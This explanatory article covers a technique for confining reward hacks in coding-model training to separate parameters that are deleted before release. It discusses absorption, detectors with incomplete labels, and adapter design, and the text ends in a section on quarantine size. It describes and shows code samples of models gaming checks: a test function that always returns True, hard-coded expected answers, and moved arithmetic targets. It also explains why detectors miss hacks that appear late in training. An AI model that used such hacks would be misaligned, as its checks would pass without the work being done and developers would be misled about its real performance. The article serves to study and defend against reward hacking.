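# Removing reward hacks by quarantining them in separate parameters: absorption, incomplete labels and lost coding skill

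## Reward hacks in coding environments and the idea of quarantining them

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a machine-learning model reward during training while defeating the purpose of the task. For example, a language model learning to program by trial and error can rewrite the tests that score its programs instead of writing programs that pass them. AI developers use automatic detectors to find hacks in the training data, but the detectors miss some. Quarantine methods let the model keep learning from the flagged attempts but confine the resulting changes to a small, separate set of its parameters, which the developer deletes before releasing the model. The method works if deleting these parameters also removes the hacks that the detectors missed and leaves the model's honest programming skill intact.

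### Learning to code from test results

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in a text and gives a probability for each possible continuation. Its *parameters* are the function's adjustable numbers, and larger models have billions of them. Training changes the parameters in small steps. Each step is based on a *gradient*, which gives how much a small change to each parameter would improve or worsen the model's score on the training data. Each training example contributes its own gradient, and the computer adds these together. A programmer can therefore let an example change some parameters and not others, which is the only mathematical requirement for quarantining.

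Developers mostly train coding models in two ways. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate a fixed set of written examples. In *on-policy reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks, and each training step makes the well-rewarded attempts more likely. "On-policy" means that the attempts come from the current version of the model, so the training data change as the model does. Once a hack starts earning high reward, the next batch of attempts contains more of it.

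For code, the reward usually comes from running tests. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs on problems from the programming site LeetCode, in which a program earned half a point for compiling and three more for passing the tests. The model wrote attempts at the same problem in groups of 16 to 64. The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The resulting number, the *advantage*, sets how strongly training reinforces or suppresses that attempt.

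On problems that the model cannot yet solve, one lucky hack gets all the positive reinforcement. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts at a hard problem compile but fail, and the other collects the full 3.5 points through a hack. The hack's advantage is about +3.9, while each failed attempt gets about −0.26. A complete attempt, from prompt to reward, is called an *episode*, though papers also use "trajectory" or "rollout".

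### Replacing the tests and hard-coding the answers

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built an environment around an arithmetic game. The model receives some numbers and a target, say 44, 19, 35 and 98, and must combine the numbers to reach the target, using each exactly once. (Here 44 + 19 + 35 will do.) The task comes as two files. `solution.py` holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and `test.py` holds a function that checks the answer. The model hands back both files, and the environment pays out if the returned test passes. Nothing stops the model from returning this:

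```python
def verify_solution(numbers, target, expr):
    return True
```

Any answer now passes, even a wrong one. Khalifa and colleagues therefore distinguish two rewards. Training uses only the *proxy reward*, which is 1 when the returned test passes. The *true reward* is 1 when the answer solves the original problem. A hack is an episode with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. In the same environment, the model can also change the target in `solution.py` to a number it can reach.

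The hack a model learns depends on its earlier training. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model. Hacks appeared in 1.2% of these solutions because the researchers, following common practice, had kept every solution that passed its own tests. After reinforcement learning, the model hacked in 96% of its episodes, always by tampering with the test file. A smaller model from the same family, trained without the fine-tuning, hacked in about 60% of its episodes, always by moving the target.

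Hard-coding leaves the tests alone. In one of the environments that Deng and colleagues used, the prompt displays a few example tests, and a program that passes only those still earns full reward. One problem asks for the number of ways to colour a grid of *m* by *n* cells. In condensed form, a hacking answer amounts to this:

```python
def colorTheGrid(self, m, n):
    answers = {(1, 1): 3, (1, 2): 6, (5, 5): 580986}
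    return answers.get((m, n), 0)
```

The program contains the three expected outputs and no method for computing a fourth. This kind of hack is harder to detect than a rewritten test file, which a script can compare with the original. A program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones may be a hack or an honest attempt with a bug. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a case of this confusion. The group had built a library of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, and many of the "hacks" in one of its training runs turned out to be honest but buggy attempts that a weak test had let through.

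### Why hacks that appear late go unlabeled

A *detector*, also called a monitor, flags episodes as hacking. It can be a hand-written rule, a small classifier, or another language model that reads the transcript. Developers design it around hacks that somebody has already seen. Reinforcement learning can then make other hacks common that were previously too rare to notice.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) gives the cleanest, though also the most artificial, demonstration that rarity delays a hack without preventing it. The company asked a model of about one billion parameters for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded a single word. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56% of the stories before training and in half of them after 18 steps. "Ocean" started at 0.47% and took 44 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and was still climbing at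 step 100, when it had reached 47.7%. A developer who read 500 stories before training to decide what the detector should look for would have about a 45% chance of never seeing "Tuesday".

EleutherAI tested a case closer to real code, with exploits that take more ingenuity to find than a planted keyword. It fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b, an open model, on examples of exploits and sampled its answers at successive checkpoints. Four kinds of exploit, including the abuse of Python's tools for inspecting running code, never appeared before checkpoint 25. By checkpoint 228, the model used them in 44% of its attempts at the relevant problems. More complicated exploits generally appeared later, but not always. Because this was supervised fine-tuning on problems that contained hints, it shows that different kinds of hack can appear at different times but doesn't predict when they would appear in a reinforcement-learning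 run.

A second difficulty is that a detector suited to one stage of training may work badly at another. In the same experiment, the researchers searched the model's written reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". No such word appeared in the reasoning for 62.5% of the 56 hacks at checkpoint 15, but by checkpoint 44 that share had dropped to about 17%. The hacks looked accidental at first and deliberate later.

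The initial hack rate alone is not enough to predict when hacking will become common. Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled episodes are hacks, and they found that a model with a higher initial hack rate could reach that point later than one with a lower rate. Onset also changed with the learning rate and the order of the problems, and it came earlier when the model made more attempts per problem. In the environment with visible tests, blatant hard-coding was at first much rarer than ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass, but it came to dominate. A detector tuned to the early mix of failures would therefore have had few examples of hard-coding.

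Models do not always start hacking late in training. When EleutherAI tried to produce hacking in two Qwen 3 models by reinforcement learning, the models learned it very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Six of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained without prior fine-tuning never took up hacking.

Commercial developers do face this problem at scale, though. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's propensity to hack until late in training. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and hacks and misconfigurations were outpacing its ability to filter or fix them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for various problems. Some flawed environments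 still escape detection, and in some cases human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. The 10% figure counts environments, so it does not measure the share of hacking episodes that a detector misses. Still, these problems show that even a well-resourced developer may not have labels for everything.

### Add, route, ablate

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the technique that quarantining is based on. Gradient routing controls which parameters each training example's gradient can change. The model still computes its output with all the parameters that are switched on, including those the example can't change. Cloud and colleagues used the technique mainly to remove knowledge. In one experiment, they trained a small model on children's stories, routed what it learned from stories about forests and trees into added neurons, and then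 deleted those neurons. They called this procedure Expand, Route, Ablate.

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied gradient routing to reward hacking in language models. They used models with up to 8 billion parameters for reinforcement learning and up to 32 billion for supervised fine-tuning.

1. Add parameters. An *adapter* is a small set of new parameters attached to an already trained model, whose original parameters stay frozen. Ward and colleagues attach two. One holds the *retained parameters*, which will stay in the released model. The other holds the *quarantine parameters*, which will not. (The papers speak of retain and forget parameters.)
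2. Route the flagged episodes. The model writes its programs with both adapters switched on. When the detector flags an episode, the gradient from that episode changes only the quarantine. If *g* is the gradient that an episode sends to the retained parameters, training multiplies it by 0 for a flagged episode and by 1 for an unflagged one.
3. Ablate. After training, the developer switches off or deletes the quarantine. What is left is the *deployed configuration*.

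Quarantining deliberately leaves the full reward in place for hacks that the detector flags. If the developer reduced the reward for flagged episodes, the hacks with the highest reward would be those that the detector misses, and training would push the model towards them. In a quarantine, the detector's flags don't affect the reward and determine only which parameters store what the model learns from the hack.

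A detector that misses some hacks cannot fully separate hacks from honest work, so routing divides episodes into three groups. *Flagged* episodes update only the quarantined parameters. *Trusted clean* episodes are ones the developer has independent reason to think free of hacks, for instance because their environment offers no way to cheat. Ward and colleagues used ordinary LeetCode problems for this purpose in their main reinforcement-learning experiment. The model works on these episodes with the quarantine switched off, so that training improves the configuration the developer will release. These training steps are called *anchor updates*. All other episodes are *unlabeled* and update both sets of parameters. Most of them are honest work, but some contain undetected hacks.

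### Ten thousand episodes

A detector's *recall* (or label coverage) is the share of hacking episodes that it flags. Its *precision* is the share of flagged episodes that are hacks. For example, if a batch of 10,000 episodes contains 2,000 hacks, and a detector flags 1,200 of them along with 200 honest episodes, its recall is 60% and its precision is about 86%.

| | Hacks | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
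| Flagged | 1,200 | 200 | 1,400 |
| Unlabeled | 800 | 7,800 | 8,600 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

Recall is 60% (1,200 of 2,000) and precision is about 86% (1,200 of 1,400). The 8,600 unlabeled episodes still contain 800 hacks, so discarding the flagged episodes would reduce the share of hacks from 20% to a little over 9%. Khalifa and colleagues found that a 1.2% share of hacks in the fine-tuning data was enough to set off hacking in several models once they underwent reinforcement learning with an exploitable reward.

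In a real run, nobody knows the sums in the right-hand column or the total of 2,000 hacks. Precision is fairly easy to estimate by reading a sample of the flagged episodes, but estimating recall requires searching the unflagged episodes for hacks the detector missed. Even if we know that recall is 60%, we don't know which hacks were missed. The 800 may be a random selection, or the detector may catch every rewritten test file and no hard-coded answers. A recognisable kind of hack that the detector never flags is a *blind spot*. Blind spots are a harder problem than random misses because the quarantine receives no labeled examples of that kind of hack.

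Whether quarantining works depends on two quantities that the table does not contain. The first is how much the retained parameters learn about hacking from the 800 missed hacks, which update both sets of parameters. The developer hopes for *absorption*, in which these episodes strengthen hacking features that already exist in the quarantine instead of creating new ones in the retained parameters. The opposite outcome is *leakage*, in which the retained parameters learn to hack and the deletion does not reach them. Comparing the *residual hack rate*, which is how often the deployed configuration still hacks, with the rate before training shows which outcome occurred. The second quantity is how much of the programming skill learned from honest episodes the developer deletes along with the hacks. The 7,800 unlabeled honest episodes update both sets, while the 200 that the detector flagged by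 mistake update only the quarantine.

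## How hacks from unlabeled episodes can end up in the quarantine

When an undetected hack updates both sets of parameters, the routing rule doesn't send more of the update to the quarantine than to the other parameters. In the example of 10,000 episodes, quarantining can remove more hacking than discarding the flagged episodes only if training on the 1,200 flagged hacks changes how much the model learns from the 800 missed ones, or where it stores what it learns.

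### The absorption hypothesis

Cloud and colleagues noticed that routing only some of the examples on a topic seemed to confine much of what the model learned from the rest. They proposed absorption as the explanation, in three steps:

1. Training on the labeled examples creates features in the routed region that are useful beyond those examples. A *feature* is an internal signal that responds to some property of the text and affects the output. In a coding model, one might respond to an editable test file and make tampering more likely.
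2. The region stays switched on when the model processes related examples that have no label. Its features contribute to the predictions on those examples and make the errors smaller.
3. Smaller errors produce smaller gradients, so the model does not learn the same features again elsewhere.

Absorption may also reinforce itself, because unlabeled examples strengthen the features that absorb them. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes unlabeled examples as following the path of least resistance.

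The hypothesis depends on the features being general enough. Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model and routed the gradients for the word "California" to one dimension of the model's internal state. That dimension also became associated with Oregon, Texas, Sacramento and other words whose gradients they had not routed. But related words have similar representations in most language models, so some of this overlap might have appeared wherever the model stored "California".

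In a larger model, they routed 20 words related to virology. Deleting the routed region raised the model's prediction error, or *loss*, by about 1.7 on virology text and 1.9 on ordinary web text. Virology text was affected more than web text only after they fine-tuned the model briefly on web text and then retrained it on two virology examples. The loss was then 0.18 above its original level on virology and 0.03 above on web text. Leaving the 20 routed words out of the calculation barely changed the virology figure, which suggests that the region had stored more than those words. But the retraining used far more web text than virology text, which could explain part of the gap.

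Ward and colleagues ran a test that is closer to reward hacking. During training, their 8-billion-parameter model had learned to replace the test file with one that always passes. They then gave it LeetCode problems in the same two-file format, with the quarantine still switched on. It hacked in about 40% of its attempts, up from 11.5% before training. Most of these hacks hard-coded the expected answers, which had not been possible in the training environment. The features in the quarantine therefore carried over to a different kind of hack. They carried over less well to prompts that looked less like the training environment, where the hack rate stayed within about two percentage points of the original model's in four of five variants.

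Cloud and colleagues also ran their forest-story experiment with only some of the forest stories labeled. The result is relevant to the second step, in which the routed region has to be switched on for unlabeled examples. They compared gradient routing with DEMix, an older design that has one block of parameters, or *expert*, for each topic and uses only one expert per layer on any given story. DEMix sent the unlabeled forest stories to the general expert, so the forest expert wasn't used to predict them. When labels were incomplete, deleting DEMix's forest expert made the model better at predicting forest stories. Gradient routing removed more of the model's ability to predict forest stories than data filtering did.

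The contrast fits the hypothesis, but it has other possible explanations. DEMix's forest expert had seen only the labeled forest stories, so it may have been undertrained. Cloud and colleagues also let the original parameters' learning rate go negative on routed words. A negative learning rate pushes parameters away from what an example would teach them, which could remove forest knowledge without absorption. Their method also made the model worse at other stories, in proportion to the amount of data they routed.

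### Fewer hacks, smaller updates or a smaller share

Ward and colleagues separate three mechanisms that could protect the retained parameters. Roughly speaking, what those parameters learn from undetected hacks is a product of three quantities:

*number of undetected hacks* × *size of the update from each* × *share of the update that reaches the retained parameters*

Each mechanism reduces one of the three.

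**Preempted exploration** reduces the number of undetected hacks. If the model already earns full reward through hacks that the detector flags, it gains little by discovering others. In the earlier example of 16 attempts, the lone hack had an advantage of about +3.9. If eight of the failures were instead flagged hacks with the same reward, that advantage would drop to about +0.9 under standard GRPO. Ward and colleagues leave flagged episodes out of the average they subtract from each reward, so in their version it would drop only to about +1.8.

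They believe this happened in their main reinforcement-learning experiment. The detector recognised only test functions that always pass. The model came to use this hack in up to 38% of its episodes, while the hacks that the detector could not recognise never became common. The retained parameters stayed nearly free of hacking, but they had few undetected hacks to learn from, so the experiment provides little evidence about the other two mechanisms.

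Preempted exploration cannot be the whole explanation. Ward and colleagues got good results with a 32-billion-parameter model in supervised fine-tuning, where the training examples are fixed in advance and the model therefore cannot produce fewer undetected hacks. In some of their small reinforcement-learning environments, the model kept producing undetected hacks throughout training.

**Inoculation** reduces the size of each update. Training computes the error with both adapters switched on, so if the features in the quarantine already make an undetected hack likely, the model has little left to learn from it. The name comes from *inoculation prompting*, in which developers add an instruction to misbehave during training and remove it afterwards.

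**Absorption**, as Ward and colleagues use the word, reduces only the share of the update that goes to parameters outside the quarantine, because the update mostly strengthens what the quarantine already contains. This is narrower than the original hypothesis from Cloud and colleagues, whose second and third steps, in which smaller errors leave less to learn, are closer to inoculation. A quarantine that only inoculates can be trained once and then frozen, but one that absorbs has to keep learning from the unlabeled episodes.

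### A worked example with two parameters per adapter

The following numbers are an invented illustration and do not come from any experiment. Suppose a model either hacks or doesn't. A number called the *logit* determines the probability of hacking: a logit of 0 gives 50%, and a logit of −4 gives 1.8%. Each adapter has two parameters. One, *u*, sets how strongly the adapter responds to an opportunity to hack, and the other, *v*, sets how strongly that response pushes the model towards hacking. The adapter adds their product to the logit:

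logit = −4 + (*u* × *v* in the quarantine) + (*u* × *v* in the retained adapter)

The quarantine has already been trained on flagged hacks, so its *u* and *v* are both 2. In the retained adapter, both are 0.1. The logit is −4 + 4 + 0.01 = 0.01, so the probability *p* of hacking is about 0.5.

Now the model trains on a hack that the detector missed. Training raises the logarithm of *p*, and the gradient on *u* is (1 − *p*) × *v*. The gradient is about 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 in the quarantine and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 in the retained adapter. The gradients on *v* are the same, because *u* and *v* are equal.

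Under plain gradient descent, each parameter moves by its gradient times a small learning rate *η*. The product *u* × *v* then grows by about *η* × (1 − *p*) × (*u*² + *v*²), which is 4*η* in the quarantine and 0.01*η* in the retained adapter. The quarantine receives about 400 times as much of the new tendency to hack as the retained adapter, because its parameters move 20 times as far and a movement of a given size changes the output 20 times as much.

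Most developers train language models with Adam or a close variant. Adam divides each parameter's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, so parameters with small gradients can move as far as those with large ones. In the extreme case, all four parameters move by the same amount *s*. The product then grows by about *s* × (*u* + *v*), which is 4*s* in the quarantine and 0.2*s* in the retained adapter, so the ratio drops from 400:1 to 20:1.

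Even the 20 to 1 ratio applies only to the first step, because each further movement has more effect as the retained parameters grow. The next table shows the result if training continues on undetected hacks until the full model hacks with 95% probability and the developer then deletes the quarantine.

| Quarantine during training on undetected hacks | Hack probability after deletion |
|---|---|
| Starts at *u* = *v* = 0.1, like the retained adapter | 37% |
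| Starts at *u* = *v* = 2 and is frozen | 26% |
| Starts at *u* = *v* = 2 and learns, equal steps | 2.7% |
| Starts at *u* = *v* = 2 and learns, plain gradient descent | 1.8% |

Without training, the hack probability would be 1.8%. Freezing the quarantine leaves inoculation in place but prevents absorption. The retained adapter must then supply the whole increase from 50% to 95%, and much of the hacking remains after the deletion. When the quarantine can learn, it supplies most of the increase.

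The first row shows why the head start matters. Ward and colleagues use two adapters of the same size, and neither affects the output at the start of training. If an undetected hack appears before any flagged ones, the quarantine has no established feature for it to strengthen, so the model may learn the hack about equally in both adapters. Some adapter designs weaken the head start even when it exists. In a limiting case of LoRA, a widely used type of adapter, the two adapters receive identical gradients regardless of what they have already learned.

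Absorption can also occur without inoculation. Suppose the missed hack is of a new kind. The quarantine responds to the opportunity (*u* = 2) but does not yet push the model towards this hack (*v* = 0). The retained adapter has *u* = 0.1 and *v* = 0. The probability of the new hack is still 1.8%, so the quarantine has not made the update smaller. But the gradient on *v* depends on *u*, so plain gradient descent again splits the first gain about 400 to 1 in the quarantine's favour. A quarantine feature that only detects opportunities to cheat could therefore be enough for absorption.

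Inoculation has a drawback in reinforcement learning that it doesn't have with a fixed dataset, because the features that shrink each update also make the model produce more undetected hacks. In the example, the trained quarantine raises the hack probability from 1.8% to 50%. This halves the update from each hack but makes hacks 28 times as common, so the total update to the retained adapter grows about fourteenfold if the reward for each hack stays the same. GRPO gives common successes a smaller advantage, which reduces the increase to about fourfold. Inoculation reduces the total update only when the hack becomes so likely that almost nothing remains to be learned.

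Real optimizers fall somewhere between the two ratios in the example. Adam's running averages include the gradients from honest episodes. If these are about the same size in both adapters, Adam divides both adapters' gradients by similar numbers and the ratio stays closer to 400 to 1. Ward and colleagues also keep Adam from cancelling the multipliers they use for routing by computing the running average of gradient sizes as though every episode had updated both adapters normally. But each parameter's steps still depend on its own history of gradients, so Adam can still make up for small gradients in the retained adapter.

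### Gradient norms

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) looked for absorption in the gradients. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to confine the Spanish to a quarantine of about one thirty-second of each layer. Every Spanish story in the training data was correctly labeled.

After training, they gave the model test stories in both languages without applying any routing, as if the stories had no labels. For each story they measured the *gradient norm*, the overall size of the gradient, separately for the quarantine and the retained parameters. They divided each gradient norm by the norm of that set's parameters because the two sets differ so much in size. The result is a relative measure of how strongly the story would change each set.

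Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the quarantine than in the retained parameters, and English stories did the opposite. Gradients in the quarantine were also much larger for Spanish than for English, while those in the retained parameters were only slightly larger for English. Shilov and colleagues show these results as density plots and do not give a numerical ratio.

They interpret the pattern as evidence of absorption, but the experiment tests only part of the hypothesis. Because the model had trained with perfect labels, the experiment shows where gradients go once the two languages are already well separated. It does not show whether they would have separated if many Spanish stories had lacked labels during training. The relative measure can also make the quarantine's share look larger than it is. If individual weights are of similar size, the retained part of each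 layer has a norm between five and six times that of the quarantine. Equal relative gradients would then mean that the absolute gradient in the retained parameters was more than five times that in the quarantine.

Gradient norms are also an incomplete guide to what the model learns. Shilov and colleagues used AdamW, a variant of Adam, so small gradients in the retained parameters did not necessarily mean small changes. They note that the retained parameters received gradients of similar size from both languages, yet seemed to learn very little Spanish from unlabeled stories. They suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size.

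Shilov and colleagues' evidence that little Spanish leaked comes from separate training runs with incomplete labels. In one, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens (words or pieces of words), had no label. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. This is stronger evidence than the gradient norms because it measures what remained after deletion. It may still understate the leakage, because deletion can make a model assign far too low a probability to words it partly knows. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other comparisons but not in this one. The training data were fixed, so preempted exploration cannot explain the result, but either inoculation or absorption could.

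For reward hacking, the evidence from gradients is weaker. Ward and colleagues report that gradient norms did not differ strongly between the two adapters in exploratory runs in small environments, but they give no figures or experimental details, so the result is hard to judge. Their setting also differed from that of Shilov and colleagues. Spanish and English have largely different vocabularies, whereas a hack and an honest program may share most of their code. Shilov and colleagues trained their whole model from scratch, while Ward and colleagues added adapters to a trained model that already had its own features. A small change in the retained adapter might strengthen a hacking feature in the original model. On the other hand, a hack might affect only a few parameters, and a norm over the whole adapter could hide a real difference in them.

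The best evidence that more than inoculation is involved comes from the experiment with the 32-billion-parameter model. Ward and colleagues compared their method with an *inoculation adapter*, which they trained only on the labeled hacks, then froze and kept switched on while the retained adapter learned from the unlabeled data. Their own method, in which the quarantine keeps learning, performed better. Absorption predicts this result, but they trained only one model with each method and tested it on 99 tasks. The learning quarantine may also have become better at inoculating during training. Ward and colleagues conclude only that inoculation by a fixed adapter does not fully explain the result, and they call their evidence for absorption weak.

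### An experiment that could separate the mechanisms

To separate inoculation from absorption, researchers would need to hold the number of undetected hacks constant. They could record a set of episodes and train several copies of the model on the same ones in the same order. In every copy, flagged hacks would train the quarantine as usual. Only the treatment of the unlabeled episodes would differ:

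| Quarantine during unlabeled episodes | Inoculation possible | Absorption possible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched on and learning | Yes | Yes |
| Switched on but not learning | Yes | No |
| Switched off | No | No |

If the deployed configuration hacks less when the quarantine is on but not learning than when it is off, inoculation is reducing the hacking. If letting the quarantine learn from the unlabeled episodes reduces hacking further, absorption is the likely reason. The inoculation adapter resembles the middle row, except that it also stops learning from flagged hacks. Keeping the learning from flagged hacks the same in all three rows would remove one of the ambiguities in the existing comparison.

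Another problem remains, because a quarantine that learns from undetected hacks also becomes better at inoculating against later ones. Researchers could deal with this by measuring individual training steps. They would compute an update on an undetected hack, apply only the quarantine's part, and record how much more likely the hack becomes, then do the same with only the retained part. The ratio of these two increases in likelihood is the split calculated in the worked example. Unlike a gradient norm, this ratio reflects both the optimizer and the direction of the update.

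Measuring preempted exploration requires live reinforcement learning. One run would proceed normally, and a second would receive extra undetected hacks whenever the model produced fewer than a set number. If the deployed configuration avoids hacking only in the normal run, the protection came from undetected hacks being rare, and it could disappear in an environment where the detectable hacks don't work.

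## Choosing where the quarantine sits and how large it is

Each adapter in the worked example had two parameters. In a real model, the developer has to decide which parameters to set aside for deletion, how many, and how to keep flagged episodes from changing the rest.

*Transformers*, the standard design for language models, are stacks of *blocks* with two parts each. *Attention heads* bring in information from elsewhere in the text. A small network called the *MLP* then processes each position in the text separately. The *up-projection* weights compute the MLP's *hidden units*, often several thousand of them, and the *down-projection* weights combine these into the MLP's output. Hidden units are convenient to quarantine because setting a unit's weights to zero removes its whole contribution without changing the other units' weights.

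### Reserved units and added units

A developer who trains a model from scratch can reserve part of it for the quarantine. In their experiment with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units in every block. In a larger model trained on Wikipedia, they reserved 64 of 4,096 hidden units to try to confine its knowledge of biology. Reserving units leaves the deployed model with less capacity, since it runs without them.

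Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added units instead. They wanted a company to be able to switch off a single model's knowledge of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics or the programming language Lisp for some customers. Each block kept a full-sized "core" MLP and gained four smaller ones, one per subject, each about a tenth as wide as the core. The extra units make some training steps require more computation, so the researchers shortened training slightly to match the total computation of an ordinary model.

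Reserving units is harder in a model that somebody has already trained, because its existing units already do useful work. Ward and colleagues therefore freeze the finished model and add both the retained parameters and the quarantine as new hidden units in every block:

block's MLP output = MLP(*x*) + retained adapter(*x*) + quarantine(*x*)

Here *x* is the input to the MLP. The down-projections of both adapters start at zero, so adding the adapters doesn't change the model's output until training begins. For deployment, Ward and colleagues merged the adapters of their 32-billion-parameter model into its ordinary MLPs and set the quarantine's down-projection to zero. The resulting model has slightly wider MLPs and runs on standard software.

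| Model | Quarantine in each block | Share of the model's parameters | Other parameters that training changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, 64 million | 1 of 32 heads, 64 of 2,048 hidden units | 1.8% | All the rest |
| Shilov and colleagues, 254 million | 1 of 32 heads, 64 of 4,096 hidden units | 1.7% | All the rest |
| Roland and colleagues, 800 million | 640 added units per subject, beside 6,400 | 6% per subject | All the rest |
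| Ward and colleagues, 135 million | 16 added units | 0.6% | 16 other added units |
| Ward and colleagues, 8 billion | 64 added units | 0.35% | 64 other added units |
| Ward and colleagues, 32 billion | 64 added units | 0.2% | 64 other added units |

(The shares for Shilov and colleagues follow from the dimensions they published. Ward and colleagues give theirs per pair of adapters, as 1.2%, 0.7% and 0.4%.)

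In the models trained from scratch, the quarantine is much smaller than the trainable part that remains after deletion, but in the reward hacking experiments the two are the same size. The last column shows this difference, which can't be seen from the percentages.

### Masking activations or parameters

Training computes gradients backwards, from the model's output through each block. A developer can keep a flagged example from changing the retained parameters either by interrupting this backward pass or by letting it finish and discarding the gradients for those parameters.

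Cloud and colleagues blocked the gradient in a few chosen layers at the *activations*, the values that the model's units take on a particular text. Shilov and colleagues computed every gradient as usual, then set the retained parameters' gradients to zero before the optimizer used them. They did this in all blocks, but in the Spanish experiment they let both languages update the table that converts words into numbers.

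Interrupting the backward pass lets flagged data update more of the retained parameters. Layers without a mask learn from a flagged example as they would from any other, and even in a masked layer, the down-projection keeps learning. For example, suppose a retained hidden unit has the value *h* = 2 on a flagged hack, its down-projection weight is *v* = 0.5, and the gradient arriving at the MLP's output is −1.

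- The gradient on *v* is *h* × (−1) = −2.
- The gradient on the hidden unit is *v* × (−1) = −0.5. It continues backwards to the up-projection and the earlier blocks.

A mask on the activation changes the −0.5 to zero, so the up-projection (*u* in the earlier example) learns nothing from the hack. The mask doesn't change the −2, because the calculation of that gradient never passes through it, so the hack still strengthens the connection from a retained unit to the output (*v* in the earlier example).

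The interruption also disturbs quarantine units in earlier blocks, which are supposed to learn from the example. These units would normally receive part of their gradient through the retained units in later blocks, and the mask removes that part. Masking the parameters instead avoids this, because the quarantine gets the same gradient as it would without routing.

Shilov and colleagues compared these methods on the biology task, using the same quarantine size for each. By the end of training, the model with masked activations had only reached about the same losses as a model trained without the biology articles had after a fifth of its training. This comparison changes several things at once, so another variant is more informative. It masked the parameters but still let biology text update the down-projections of the MLPs and attention heads. It ended with better general knowledge than the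 fully masked model, but at any given level of general knowledge it had more biology knowledge than either the fully masked model or the models trained on filtered data, so this one change was enough to lose the advantage over filtering.

Ward and colleagues' design closes both gaps for flagged episodes because it freezes the original model and uses routing to block the retained adapter's whole gradient, including its down-projection's.

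Roland and colleagues left such a gap on purpose. They let text on a restricted subject update the core with a set probability, and tested probabilities from 0 to 1 on a small model trained on children's stories. They scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would produce the same loss. As the probability rose, the score on ordinary stories improved from 0.90 to 0.97, but the score on the topics they had tried to remove also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89. A developer who quarantines reward hacks has less reason to accept this tradeoff, since a model learns little worth keeping from a program that replaces its own tests. This is less clear for long tasks, in which a model may program competently for an hour and cheat at the end.

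### MLP adapters and LoRA

LoRA adapters are popular because training them takes little compute. Each one adds a correction to an existing weight matrix and has no hidden units with a separate nonlinear response. Ward and colleagues found that LoRA separated hacking from other behaviour less well than MLP adapters did, though they give no figures. They suggest that the cause is the way two LoRA adapters combine.

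Their argument starts from a simplified case. Suppose the frozen weight matrix is *W*, and each adapter is a full matrix of the same shape whose entries can all change freely. Call the retained one Δ₁ and the quarantine Δ₂. For an input *x*, the output is

*y* = (*W* + Δ₁ + Δ₂) *x*

The training loss *L* depends on the two adapters only through their sum. By the chain rule,

∂*L*/∂Δ₁ = ∂*L*/∂Δ₂ = (∂*L*/∂*y*) *x*ᵀ

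An unlabeled hack changes both adapters by the same amount, however much the quarantine has already learned about hacking, because neither adapter's own value gives it a larger gradient than the other. Absorption depends on the quarantine's head start, so here that head start has no effect.

The earlier worked example shows how much this could matter. The trained quarantine contributed 4 to the logit and the retained adapter contributed 0.01. If each contribution were a single free number, both would receive the same gradient, 1 − *p*. Under plain gradient descent, training on undetected hacks until the full model hacked 95% of the time would add about 1.47 to each. After deletion, the model would hack 7.4% of the time, up from 1.8% in the original example. That is still below the 26% with a frozen quarantine, because half of the new learning goes into the quarantine and is deleted with it.

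An MLP adapter has its own hidden units, so the two gradients can differ, as they did in the worked example.

But the simplified case exaggerates the problem. A real LoRA adapter is the product of two thin matrices, *A* and *B*. If *G* is the gradient on their product, the gradient on *A* is *GB*ᵀ and the gradient on *B* is *A*ᵀ*G*. An adapter with larger matrices therefore tends to receive larger gradients, much as *u* and *v* reinforced each other in the original example. Ward and colleagues expect the effect to be weaker in practice, but their derivation doesn't show how much weaker.

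Roland and colleagues, by contrast, found that the choice between small MLPs and LoRA adapters as the removable modules made little difference to what their 100-million-parameter models kept or lost. They used the same training method and the same number of parameters for each type of module.

The two findings may be compatible. All the text in Roland and colleagues' comparison had correct labels, so the modules never had to absorb unlabeled examples of a restricted subject. The problem that Ward and colleagues describe arises when an unlabeled hack updates two adapters on the same matrix. The experiments also differ in other ways. Roland and colleagues trained whole models from scratch on different subjects, while Ward and colleagues added two equal adapters to a frozen model and measured its behaviour. Repeating Roland and colleagues' comparison with half of the labels removed would test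 whether missing labels explain the different findings.

When Roland and colleagues switched on all four small MLPs together, the model's performance on virology didn't change, whereas switching on four LoRA adapters made it worse. But they had trained the LoRA adapters in a separate stage, on top of a finished core model, so the difference may be due as much to the training method as to the adapters. For now, MLP adapters are the safer choice for incomplete labels, mainly because Ward and colleagues used them for all their published results on reward hacking.

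### Too narrow or too wide

Ward and colleagues did not systematically study the quarantine's size. They expect adapters of unequal width to work too, but they double the quarantine's gradient on flagged episodes, which assumes the widths are equal.

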